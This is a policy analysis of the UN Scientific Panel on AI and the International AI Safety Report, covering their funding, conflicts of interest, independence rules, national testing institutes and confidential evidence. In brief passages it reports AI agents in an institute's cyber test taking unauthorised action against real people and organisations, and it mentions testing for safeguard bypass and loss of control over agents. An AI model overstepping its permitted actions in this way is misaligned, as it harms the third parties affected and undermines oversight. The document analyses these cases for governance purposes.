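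A pooled fund is the only one of these that directly addresses job insecurity. Donors would commit money for at least three years, without choosing which posts it paid for, and the secretariat could then offer three-year contracts. If no donor supplied more than a fifth of the money, the secretariat would lose at most a fifth of its team if one withdrew. Large donors would still have some influence, because everyone would know whose renewal mattered most. Finding the five or more donors this requires would take time, and the Panel's first report credits only four.

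The UN Panel could combine several of these. ODET or another UN office would employ the head of the team, two evaluation specialists and a senior editor in regular posts. These four would choose outside contractors, judge their work and keep the records. The other eight specialists would work at a university or at UN University, which already employs the Panel's drafters and does not draw on the UN's regular budget. At UN rates, those eight would cost about $1.7 million a year, or $5.2 million over three years. If five donors split this equally, each would pay about $350,000 a year.

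Even the four regular posts would be hard to get. They would cost nearly $900,000 a year, more than half of ODET's regular budget, and governments turned down a request for ten posts two years ago. A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and will have to decide how much of a shrinking staff to assign to AI. If the Secretary-General assigns none, the Panel could still have a technical team, but the people checking the contractors' work would be borrowed staff with other jobs to return to.

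## Protecting the text from governments, donors and companies

Governments, donors and companies can influence a report without editing it, by affecting who writes it, what it covers, which evidence is easiest to find and when the writing has to stop. The table lists eight routes of influence, each with a safeguard and a sign that the safeguard has failed.

| Route | How it could shape the text | Safeguard | Sign of failure |
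|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Whoever picks the experts leaves out known critics | Published criteria, and more candidates than seats | A member who annoyed a government loses the seat, and nobody explains why |
| Scope | A sponsor rules out awkward subjects | The experts publish how they chose and ranked topics | A topic vanishes between the outline and the report |
| Staff reporting lines | Staff write what their manager would like to read | Only the experts instruct drafters or agree to remove them | A drafter leaves suddenly, or the host's own projects get unusual praise |
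| Earmarked money | A donor pays only for subjects it favours | Pooled funds, with published amounts and conditions | A donor's favourite subject jumps the queue |
| Members' employers | A member protects an employer's product or reputation | Public declarations, and rules on when to step aside | A member edits a passage about their own employer |
| Choice of evidence | Companies supply most of the studies of their products | A label on each source showing who did and funded the work | Claims about a product cite only its maker and the maker's partners |
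| Timing | Someone moves publication to suit a political event | Dates announced well in advance | A finished report waits without a stated reason |
| Final approval | A government weakens a finding | The experts have the last word | The wording changes after they have signed off |

### The UN's position and its critics

The UN Panel is best protected at final approval. The UN states in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The disclaimer in the United Nations report adds that the Panel had full discretion over the report's content.

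This answers one question that Tucker and colleagues raised a week after the report came out, which was whether governments filter the Panel's findings as they do at the IPCC. Their other criticisms concern influence at earlier stages. The Panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions or separating money from in-kind help. It published no declarations of its members' interests. It did not explain why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. Its secretariat is also part of ODET, which has its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity.

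The complaint about priorities is the most debatable. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses the risks of child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and harm to users' mental health before catastrophic outcomes. The publicity may have created some of the impression. The Panel's web page highlights a single "central warning", that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and all three communications staff in the report's credits work for ODET. But the critics are right that readers cannot tell how the Panel ranked its topics.

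The concern about the host is harder to dismiss. The split reporting line covers only the three drafters, and no similar protection is public for the other 18 staff. According to a critic in Tech Policy Press, the Panel's proposed response to countries' dependence on foreign AI is a fund that the UN would help to run, though the Panel may have meant this only as one option. Still, a UN advisory body had recommended such a fund in 2024, so readers would want to know whether host staff had commented on this passage.

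ITU, which lent the Panel two rapporteurs, also has relationships with the companies under assessment. Common Dreams reported in July that ITU and the UN were convening a separate commission on AI whose members include Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. A year earlier, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025) carried a keynote speaker's account of how the organisers of ITU's annual AI summit had objected to a slide that put the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and three other companies beside a message about war crimes. They said the talk could go ahead only if the speaker removed the image or added hundreds of other logos. This is one person's account of a conference, and there is no sign of anything similar at the Panel. But the speaker does not describe any company asking for the change, and organisers who want companies to return the next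 year may make such demands without being asked.

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals. The Panel could carry out three of them itself:

1. Publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree, including the threshold for consensus.
2. Publish records of how it produced the report, such as meeting summaries, evidence submissions and replies to expert comments.
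3. Print competing views where members disagree, with standard terms for confidence.

The other two need governments and the UN Secretariat:

4. Publish full declarations for every member and the terms of every donation, and set up a standing committee that can make members step aside.
5. Pay for the Panel from pooled or ring-fenced money, and build a firewall between its scientific work and its secretariat.

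Most of these proposals require few resources. The one on meeting records needs some care, because a member whose home government punishes dissent might stop speaking freely if the minutes recorded who said what. A log of decisions and reasons, without names, would give outsiders most of what they need.

A disclosure can be short. The critics' article ends with a few lines stating that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation fund the authors' lab. The website's editor adds that the site has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the Panel's donors.

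### Four ways to handle conflicts of interest

Tucker and colleagues compare how three organizations handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations, the World Health Organization (WHO) discloses interests around meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review declarations in confidence. The table compares these practices with the UN Panel's arrangements.

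| | Medicines agency | WHO | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Committee members and outside experts | Experts, before they join an advisory group | Leaders, authors, review editors and support unit staff | Panel members |
| Who checks | Agency staff, using fixed rules | WHO staff | A standing committee, with help from the working groups | No public information |
| What the public sees | Each person's form, in a searchable database | A summary of relevant interests | The policy, but not the forms | Short biographies with affiliations |
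| What can follow | A limit on the person's role, or exclusion | Full, partial or no participation | The person ends the conflict or gives up the role | No public information |

The medicines agency has the strictest rules. Someone who works for a drug company cannot sit on its committees, while a doctor who led a trial of one drug usually has to stay out of decisions on that drug only. These rules suit an agency that decides on one product at a time. Most of an AI assessment is broader, but the UN Panel's first brief dealt with an incident at OpenAI. A member with a stake in OpenAI or a direct rival should have stepped aside from that brief.

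A ban on company employees would deprive the Panel of members who know how companies build and release AI systems, which the other members would then have to learn from company publications. Oweke counts four of the 40 members with primary posts at big American technology firms, a figure that leaves out companies elsewhere. CTV News names two members in such jobs: Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise while governments were still negotiating. It would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and given companies and civil society separate advisory councils. Under such a cap, the experts who took part would still need rules on which passages they should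 not work on.

WHO's rules are more flexible, because its staff can let an expert join a discussion but not the decision. WHO also learned the harm secrecy can do during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when it withheld the names of its emergency advisers to protect them from outside pressure. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who had written earlier WHO flu guidance had taken money from companies that made flu drugs. WHO published the advisers' names that August. A review the following year found no evidence of wrongdoing, but by then WHO had spent months defending advice that may have been sound.

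The IPCC keeps its conflict-of-interest forms confidential, which may encourage people to report more, but outsiders have to trust the committee that reviews them. Two features of its policy would be useful for AI assessments. The policy covers the professional staff of technical support units, who can affect a text as much as many authors do. It also distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions, so a scientist who holds a firm view but does not stand to gain from it has no conflict. If the Panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk came from its members' beliefs, a declaration form would therefore not address it, and the remedy would be a balanced team. Bengio's leading role in both assessments raises a similar problem, because agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams would be.

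The UN's 2002 rules for "experts on mission" bar Panel members from taking instructions from governments or using their position for private gain. The rules also cover human rights investigators and were not written with scientific assessments in mind. The Panel's FAQ adds that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, but it does not explain who reads the disclosures or what happens next.

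The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes its members' biographies, which are a poor substitute for declarations of interest. Bengio's lists his position as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, but does not mention who funds LawZero. The funding may be entirely proper, but a reader who wanted to check would have to research it independently, then do the same for the other 39 members. Some contributors are even harder to trace, because the credits for the Panel's first report do not name the people from the Mila community who helped with it.

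An AI assessment could combine the best parts of these regimes by publishing forms, as the medicines agency does, letting members take part in only some discussions, as WHO does, and including support staff, as the IPCC does.

### The Byline Times investigation

Four days after the Panel's first brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

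Company filings and grant records can prove that a donor has funded both an AI company and either the Panel or an institute that employs a Panel member. Proving the separate claim that the money changed what the Panel wrote would take drafts, comments or testimony from people who were in the meetings. An acknowledged conflict of interest shows that somebody had an interest that needed managing, but it does not show that a finding is wrong.

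The UN's donor list is not enough to prove either claim, because it does not show what else the donors have paid for. If the UN had published the terms of each donation and every member's declaration in July, the ties would have been public before a journalist looked for them, and the argument could have been about whether they mattered.

Ties like these are hard to avoid in this field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the same OpenAI incident as the Panel's brief, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That funder's future giving depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. A group that looks for faults in AI companies may therefore have more money to spend if those companies do well. This does not discredit its work, and a rule against all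 such links would exclude many of the people best able to investigate.

Links between sources can also mislead readers, even when no donor or government has intervened. On a personal blog, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces the Panel's claims about the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to three references. Two are Anthropic's own pages, and the third is a Mozilla post by a participant in Anthropic's cybersecurity project. Mozilla's account has some value because it had used the model, but a reader could easily mistake the three references for independent confirmations.

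### The danger of too much distance

Oweke has the opposite worry, that a panel completely cut off from governments may produce findings that are irrelevant to policy, although too much government involvement can damage its scientific credibility. Governments help shape IPCC and IPBES reports from the outline onwards, so by the time a report appears, many officials have already read it closely and know which of their decisions it affects.

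Governments have much weaker channels for influencing the UN Panel's report. At the June briefing to the General Assembly, recorded in a United Nations transcript, delegates could ask about the finished report, but it was too late to request additions.

Governments could have more say over which questions the Panel addresses without controlling its answers. They could submit questions in public, and the Panel could publish a list of those it would take up, with reasons. They could also comment on the facts in a draft, as long as the Panel published every comment with its reply. If each of the UN's 193 members sent ten comments and each reply took five minutes, the replies would take about 160 hours, or four weeks of one person's time, which even a small secretariat could manage.

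This would let governments steer the Panel towards some subjects and away from others, and the governments with the most AI officials would send the best questions. Publishing the questions would limit the damage, because everyone could see who had asked for what. The risk seems worth taking, because even a report by independent authors has no effect if officials ignore it.

Governments could also write the conflict-of-interest rules, as they do at the IPCC and IPBES. The UN Panel's members currently have to write their own. Governments could take over this job through the coming review of the Panel's terms of reference, without getting involved in the Panel's findings.

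### Whether neutral wording is neutral

A panel can resist influence from governments, donors and companies and still take a side through its vocabulary. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares four official definitions of AI and argues that the Panel, in trying to sound neutral, left the people who build the systems out of its definition. Salvaggio argues that this is a political choice because it makes harm look like something machines do by themselves.

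| Definition | What it says about objectives | Whether it mentions design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Nothing | No |

The comparison is accurate. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning developers. It mentions people shortly afterwards, but only as the source of the "human cultural traces" that systems learn from, not as designers.

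Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that the people responsible for harms are effectively absent from the whole report. In the executive summary, the Panel states that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and warns about a small number of firms holding so much capability. Salvaggio approvingly quotes another line, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

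Definitions do spread, which supports the argument. The EU took most of the wording of its definition from the OECD's 2023 text, and a country with few AI lawyers might well borrow the Panel's. But a law can hold companies responsible even if its definition of AI doesn't mention people. The EU's law does this by placing duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems.

Going back to the 2019 wording would not be neutral either. Researchers disagree about whether training can give a system goals that nobody chose, and the Panel concluded in its September brief that it can. A definition in which humans set all the objectives would settle that dispute in advance. Salvaggio is therefore right that no wording is free of choices, though this applies equally to the alternatives. The Panel could have avoided most of the problem with two sentences that few of its members would dispute:

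Companies and other developers design and train AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. These systems can behave in ways their developers did not intend.

The argument is more useful when applied to individual sentences. The Panel writes that "sycophantic AI behaviour", meaning answers that reinforce whatever a user already believes, has been linked to deaths. The sentence could include the fact that companies trained those chatbots and chose to release them, without assigning motives. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, wants the Panel to name profit as the reason for such harms. That is a claim about why companies acted as they did, so the Panel should make it only with evidence, such as internal documents. In general, drafters can name whoever made a decision when the evidence identifies them, and explain their motives only when there is evidence for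 those too.

### A minimum set of published rules

The Panel could adopt most of the following rules before its report in May 2027, though those on donations and staff need the UN Secretariat's agreement. The Safety Report could use the rules too. An outsider could check compliance with each rule without access to confidential files.

1. **Interests.** Every member, drafter and rapporteur publishes a yearly declaration of employers, grants, shares and the main funders of their institute. Anyone can compare it with company filings and grant databases.
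2. **Stepping aside.** The report lists who stayed out of which passages. A member who declares a job at a company and took part in a passage about it should be easy to spot.
3. **Money.** The secretariat publishes the amount, period and conditions of each donation, including loans of staff. Donors' own accounts should show the same figures.
4. **Topics.** The experts publish their ranked list of topics, with reasons, before drafting starts. Readers can set it beside the finished contents page.
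5. **Agreement.** The rules state how many members must support a finding, and the report prints any dissent. A report with 40 authors and no dissent in several editions would deserve some suspicion.
6. **Staff.** The rules name who instructs the drafters and who can remove them. The secretariat publishes the host's comments on drafts, along with those from governments and companies, and the replies.
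7. **Sources.** The reference list marks work that a company did or paid for, if the report discusses that company. A student could test this on fifty references in a day or two.
8. **Dates.** The secretariat announces the evidence cut-off and publication date at least six months ahead for annual reports, and explains any change.
9. **Enforcement.** A standing committee, with a majority from outside the assessment, handles complaints and publishes a yearly count of declarations received, members who stepped aside and complaints upheld. If all three numbers stay at zero while members work for AI companies, the committee is probably not doing its job.

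## Dividing the work between national institutes and international panels

Even a panel that followed all nine of these rules would depend on others for its evidence. Neither international report involves testing AI models, so both rely on what companies, researchers and national institutes publish.

A national institute's early, confidential access to models makes it valuable to its own government, but it can lose that access. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched several new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from Britain's AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because the developers are American. The White House wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's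 *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Earlier that month, AISI had also not received access to another Anthropic model.

AISI had access again by November, when it tested an OpenAI model shortly before release. But companies decide whether to grant early access, and the US government can evidently delay it. A new institute in a smaller country would probably get less early access.

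Institutes also answer to politicians. Officials at CAISSI, the US institute, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An international panel cannot say much about the quality of tests without knowing the rules for them.

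### Who should do which job

The table divides six jobs according to what each side is able to do. The last column is a judgement, not an existing agreement.

| Job | National institutes | International panels | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can test unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Can point out models and risks that nobody has tested | Institutes |
| Method standards | Know from experience which methods work | Can judge whether different testers' results are comparable | Institutes, acting together |
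| Synthesis | Can summarise their own results | Can weigh all the public evidence, including criticism of institutes | Panels |
| Incident review | Can investigate quickly and may see confidential logs | Can compare incidents and draw general lessons | Institutes for the facts, panels for the lessons |
| Advice to governments | Can recommend action, in private if necessary | Can give every government the same findings, without recommendations | Institutes for their own governments |
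| Help for countries without an institute | Can lend tests, training and staff | Can explain what the evidence means for countries with fewer resources | Both |

Incident review is the hardest job to assign, because an institute can have an incident of its own. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 disclosed that some AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published it a week after its security team noticed the problem, which is quick, but an organisation shouldn't be the only one to investigate its own accident.

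In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looked at how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage high-risk systems, and one of its members pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The Panel can't provide that scrutiny because it has no investigators and no power to demand logs. Another country's institute would be a better choice, since it would understand the technology and could sign a confidentiality agreement. The Panel could then assess what the institute published.

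### The network of institutes

The institutes can already work together through an international network. According to the AI Security Institute, its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Counting every EU country, the network covers 35 of the UN's 193 members. China and India have their own AI safety bodies but do not belong to the network.

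The members first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The old name also no longer suited two of the largest members, the British and American institutes, which had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

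The network's remit is now mainly the science of testing. This fits well with the two international reports, because the institutes can agree on how to measure something without agreeing on what governments should do about it.

The UK became the Network Coordinator at the same meeting. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this role as supporting coordination among members and guiding work on shared methods. There is no sign of a separate secretariat with its own staff. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had proposed a secretariat with a small permanent team in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. It also proposed three levels of membership. Countries with an institute would make the decisions, countries with a newer interest in AI safety would get some shared resources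 and join working groups, and others could take part in particular projects as observers. The middle level would be a cheap way to include countries that can't afford an institute, but AISI still listed the same ten members in 2026.

The network's members have agreed on some methods. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the US standards agency NIST, announces a list of key practices and open questions for automated tests. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first full guidance document around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for independent testers and covers choosing a test to suit its purpose, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping logs.

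Comparability matters most in an international report. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at a task and another gives it one, nobody can sensibly combine their scores. A synthesis team can save a lot of time if both institutes follow the same guidance and publish their settings.

### What the joint tests found

The network's members learned how much such settings matter by testing models together. They ran three joint exercises in their first year.

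| Exercise | Design | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages | Small differences in method changed the results |
| First half of 2025 | Members led by Singapore tested two models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Safeguards varied between languages, and people had to check the AI systems that graded the answers |
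| July 2025 | Members tested AI agents for data leaks and fraud (led by Singapore) and for cyber skills (led by the UK) | Testers needed to read what the agents did as well as their final scores |

The institutes learned more from these exercises about testing than about which models are dangerous. In the first two, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no company had to trust ten governments with confidential information. The third included some closed models but relied on public tests.

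Joint testing of unreleased models has involved far fewer countries. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. By September 2026 the White House was asking companies to delay British access to their models. The network can improve its members' methods, but it does not give them equal access to the most important models.

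### How the EU and the OECD differ

Unlike the international reports, the scientific panel created by the EU's AI Act is meant to help the European Commission enforce the law. It can have up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers, so the company researchers on the UN Panel could not serve on it. If its members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission can then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, and may appoint panel members to do the evaluation. Neither international report has comparable powers, and a panel that could trigger an investigation would find it harder to stay out of policy.

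The OECD mostly collects and organises information. It tracks AI incidents through news coverage, publishes companies' voluntary accounts of how they manage risks, and has developed scales that compare AI with human abilities such as language and problem solving. Both international reports can draw on this work, but the incident data leave out anything the news doesn't cover, and companies write the risk management accounts themselves.

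### One finding, from test to report

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The table tracks this finding, with test dates from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Dates after 1 December are estimates or plans.

| Date | Step | Who could use the result |
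|---|---|---|
| 10–13 November 2026 | AISI tests a pre-release version of the newer model | AISI and anyone it told |
| About 18 November | OpenAI releases the model and gives it the company's own "Critical" rating for cyber capability | The public had OpenAI's rating but not AISI's results |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results | Everyone |
| Mid-January to late February 2027 | A UN Panel brief could appear, if it took as long as the first one | Governments, with an expert assessment |
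| May 2027 | The UN Panel's comprehensive report is due | Governments, alongside evidence on other risks |
| No date announced | Third edition of the Safety Report | Unknown |

AISI published a summary, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and a technical paper by its cyber team, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It reported how many attempts succeeded, how long they took and what they cost, and disclosed a misconfiguration in the set-up.

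AISI tested versions of the models with cyber safeguards disabled, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. AISI also does not appear to have released the simulated network, so an outside team could check AISI's reasoning but not repeat the test. The results stayed private for 18 days after the tests ended, and the model was on sale for most of that time.

British ministers could have known about the result much sooner than most other governments, which had to wait for a blog post in English. The National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the British government, had reviewed the network's design. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish a letter that had briefed him on growing AI risks. Whether or not the letter drew on this test, a government with its own institute can ask about a result before publication.

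The Safety Report's 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. If a third edition followed the same calendar, AISI's result would miss the cut-off by one day. The chair could add a note or the team could issue a Key Update, but neither is certain while the next edition has no date. The UN Panel could publish a brief sooner, although Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

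When either report uses the finding, it should name AISI as the source, state that the safeguards were off, and explain that one institute tested one company's models. AISI expects to test other companies' models, so the UN Panel may have more results to compare by May. Because AISI helps to run the Safety Report's secretariat, someone from outside AISI should decide how much weight that report gives the finding.

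### Using evidence that has to stay secret

An international report can deal with confidential test results in three ways. Its experts can use only public evidence, they can accept summaries that an institute has cleared for release, or a few named experts can read the full results under secure conditions.

Both reports appear to rely only on public evidence. The United Nations describes the UN Panel's assessments as "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and both reports' reference lists contain published work. Any reader can therefore check a claim, and no government can ask the experts to accept one without published evidence. But the experts learn about a new danger only when an institute or company decides to publish, and they don't know how many other results remain unpublished. If companies object more often to the publication of bad results than good ones, the public record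 will make AI systems look safer than they are.

Cleared summaries are also in use, though neither report has a formal arrangement for them. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, pools results from two years of testing into general trends. Once an institute publishes such a summary, anyone can cite it, but the institute chooses what to leave out.

AISI summarises an article for the network in which Canada's institute argues that testers should be open about a test's purpose and methods but practise "selective disclosure", withholding material such as new ways of bypassing safeguards and data on chemical, biological or cyber hazards. This would keep the material from criminals and out of the training data of future models, which could otherwise learn the test answers.

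That rule is sensible for a single test, but the experts writing an international report also need to know about the tests that an institute did not publish. Institutes could send the experts working on both reports a short yearly summary of how many models they tested, for which risks, how many results they published, and their general reasons for withholding the rest. If AISI had tested twenty models for a biological risk and published results for four, the experts would at least know that they were seeing a fifth of the results. Most of the information in this summary would not help an attacker.

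Secure reading doesn't seem to be in use for either report, though it is common elsewhere. Experts at the European Medicines Agency read companies' confidential data and publish an assessment with the commercial secrets removed. The EU's AI law also requires members of its scientific panel to keep what they learn confidential.

Sharing government secrets with panel members would be much harder at the UN. The UN Panel has members from the US, China and Russia, and none of those governments is likely to let all 40 members read its secrets. If only members from friendly countries could read a document, the others would have to accept a finding they couldn't check. A member who signed a government's secrecy agreement would also have legal duties to that government, despite having promised not to take instructions from any government. The Safety Report would face the same problem to a lesser degree,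 since it has fewer countries to satisfy.

Secure reading would be better used to let one institute check another's summary. Japan's institute, for example, could read AISI's full results and publicly confirm that the summary was fair. The UN Panel would then have the word of two governments instead of one, and none of its members would need access to secrets. This wouldn't persuade everyone, because the two governments are allies. It would also catch careless omissions more reliably than deliberate ones.

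### What countries without a frontier developer need

Most governments will never test an unreleased model. In November 2026 the UN Panel published its second thematic brief, on building AI capacity, just before an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the brief's main argument, that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build smaller systems for particular tasks.

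The Panel found that all of these routes depend on data, suitable computing power, skills and working institutions. It considers local data the most reusable of these for countries, although local data currently attracts the least investment. A country with good local data can adapt an open language model on rented computers at modest cost. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from a network of UN innovation staff, adds that specialised systems have already brought documented benefits in health and farming.

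The brief reports that models perform much worse in many languages that are scarce in their training data, and that users can bypass safeguards more easily in some of these languages. In their second joint exercise, the institutes also found that safeguards varied between languages. A model that passed its safety tests in English may therefore be less safe in Telugu or Kiswahili, and a British institute would need speakers of those languages to find out.

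The Panel suggests developing test questions with help from native speakers, which is realistic for a country without an institute. A few researchers at a local university could write several hundred questions about health advice, fraud or elections and try them on the models people there use. France's institute has published advice for testers with little money, which AISI also summarises. It recommends that they first ask what decision a test will inform, then start with quick tests and go deeper only if these find something.

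The brief is less convincing on risk. According to Xinhua, the Panel concluded that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" while preparing to share in the benefits. A country that chooses a small farming model avoids some problems, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, but criminals can still use someone else's frontier model to attack its hospitals. AISI published its cyber result nine days after Xinhua's story. A government that had read only the capacity brief could easily have underestimated how much that result mattered to its own country.

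Countries without an institute need local testing, which other countries' institutes can support with tools and training. They also need someone to explain what foreign tests mean for them. The UN Panel is well placed to explain this because its reports go to every government.

### Whether to keep two reports

Bengio chairs one of the two reports and co-chairs the other, and their subjects partly overlap. In an FAQ, the United Nations answers the question of duplication by saying that the Panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses". It contrasts the Panel with one-off reports and temporary initiatives but does not name the Safety Report. The answer is fair about membership, because nothing else represents so many countries, but much less convincing about frontier risk. At the July launch, Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic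 harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and the Panel's first brief was about losing control of AI agents. Both subjects are central to the Safety Report.

The main argument for merging the reports is that it would save time. Few people can judge a new study of AI agents, and the two secretariats ask many of the same people to write or comment. Officials in small governments would have one document to read instead of two. A merged report could also combine the Safety Report's experienced writers with the UN's legitimacy, and give the Safety Report the long-term home that the UK has promised to find.

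A merger would probably mean the UN absorbing the Safety Report, because only the General Assembly can change the Panel's terms of reference. The combined report would inherit the Panel's ban on military subjects and its need for broad agreement among 40 members. The UN would also have to find money for writers whom the UK has been paying. A single report would be easier to block. The US has distanced itself from both assessments in 2026, but a government that wanted to stop them would currently have to block each one separately, under different rules.

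Specialising would keep both institutions and reduce the duplication. The Safety Report would cover risks at the frontier, and the UN Panel would cover wider effects on work, rights, education and development. The Safety Report has already moved this way by narrowing its scope, and only the UN Panel is doing work like the capacity brief. Critics who think the Panel gives too much space to catastrophic risk would presumably welcome this division.

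A complete split would be a mistake, though. The UN Panel's mandate covers risks, so it can't leave the worst ones to a report that the UK commissions. Governments outside the Safety Report would then get their only assessment of frontier risk from a process they had no part in. Some findings also belong in both reports. If a frontier model makes a cyberattack cheaper, that is both a technical result and a threat to a clinic with no security staff.

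The third option is to keep two reports as a check on each other. Its value depends on how independent they are. Suppose each report has a probability *p* of missing an important error, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reports each miss one error in five, and the misses are unrelated, both reports will miss 4% of errors. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12%. If the reports always miss the same errors, both will miss 20%, and the second report adds nothing as a check. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a shared leader, shared advisers and a shared pool of studies must all raise it.

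The check has still had some value, since a reader who compared the two reports' findings on AI and jobs could see that the Safety Report's were more precise. But neither secretariat is responsible for making such comparisons.

Specialising with a small, deliberate overlap looks best. Each year the two teams could choose two or three important questions, answer them separately and publish a page on where they differ. This would suit the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. For everything else on frontier risk, the Panel could start from the Safety Report, check its main findings and explain what they mean for countries without developers. If the Safety Report kept coming out in February and the Panel's report in May, the Panel would have about three months to do this.

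The two reports should also have different leaders. Bengio's position at the UN ends in 2029 at the latest, and no further extension of his term at the Safety Report has been announced. The simplest change would be for the UK to appoint someone else to chair the third edition. The report would lose a chair whom many governments already know and trust, and a newcomer would need time to learn the job. The change would still be worthwhile if the new chair were willing to disagree with Bengio in print.

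### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
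- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims gives a role to an international assessment, and the announcement mentions neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel. The independent experts in the third aim sound like testers or auditors who would check individual companies rather than weigh the evidence as a whole.

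Under the announcement, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham is offering AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. The offer could help governments without an institute. But AISI would be proposing standards, testing models against them and advising foreign governments on the results, while also helping to run the Safety Report. With the UK also coordinating the network of institutes, other governments may reasonably wonder who is checking AISI's work.

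A sentence or two in the Compact could deal with part of this. If developers agreed to report incidents, they could send a public version to both international reports when they inform national institutes. The G20 could also ask the UN Panel to assess each year whether the evidence shows the four aims are being met. This would give the Panel specific questions from governments, which it currently lacks, and the G20 would get an answer from people who don't work for any of its members.
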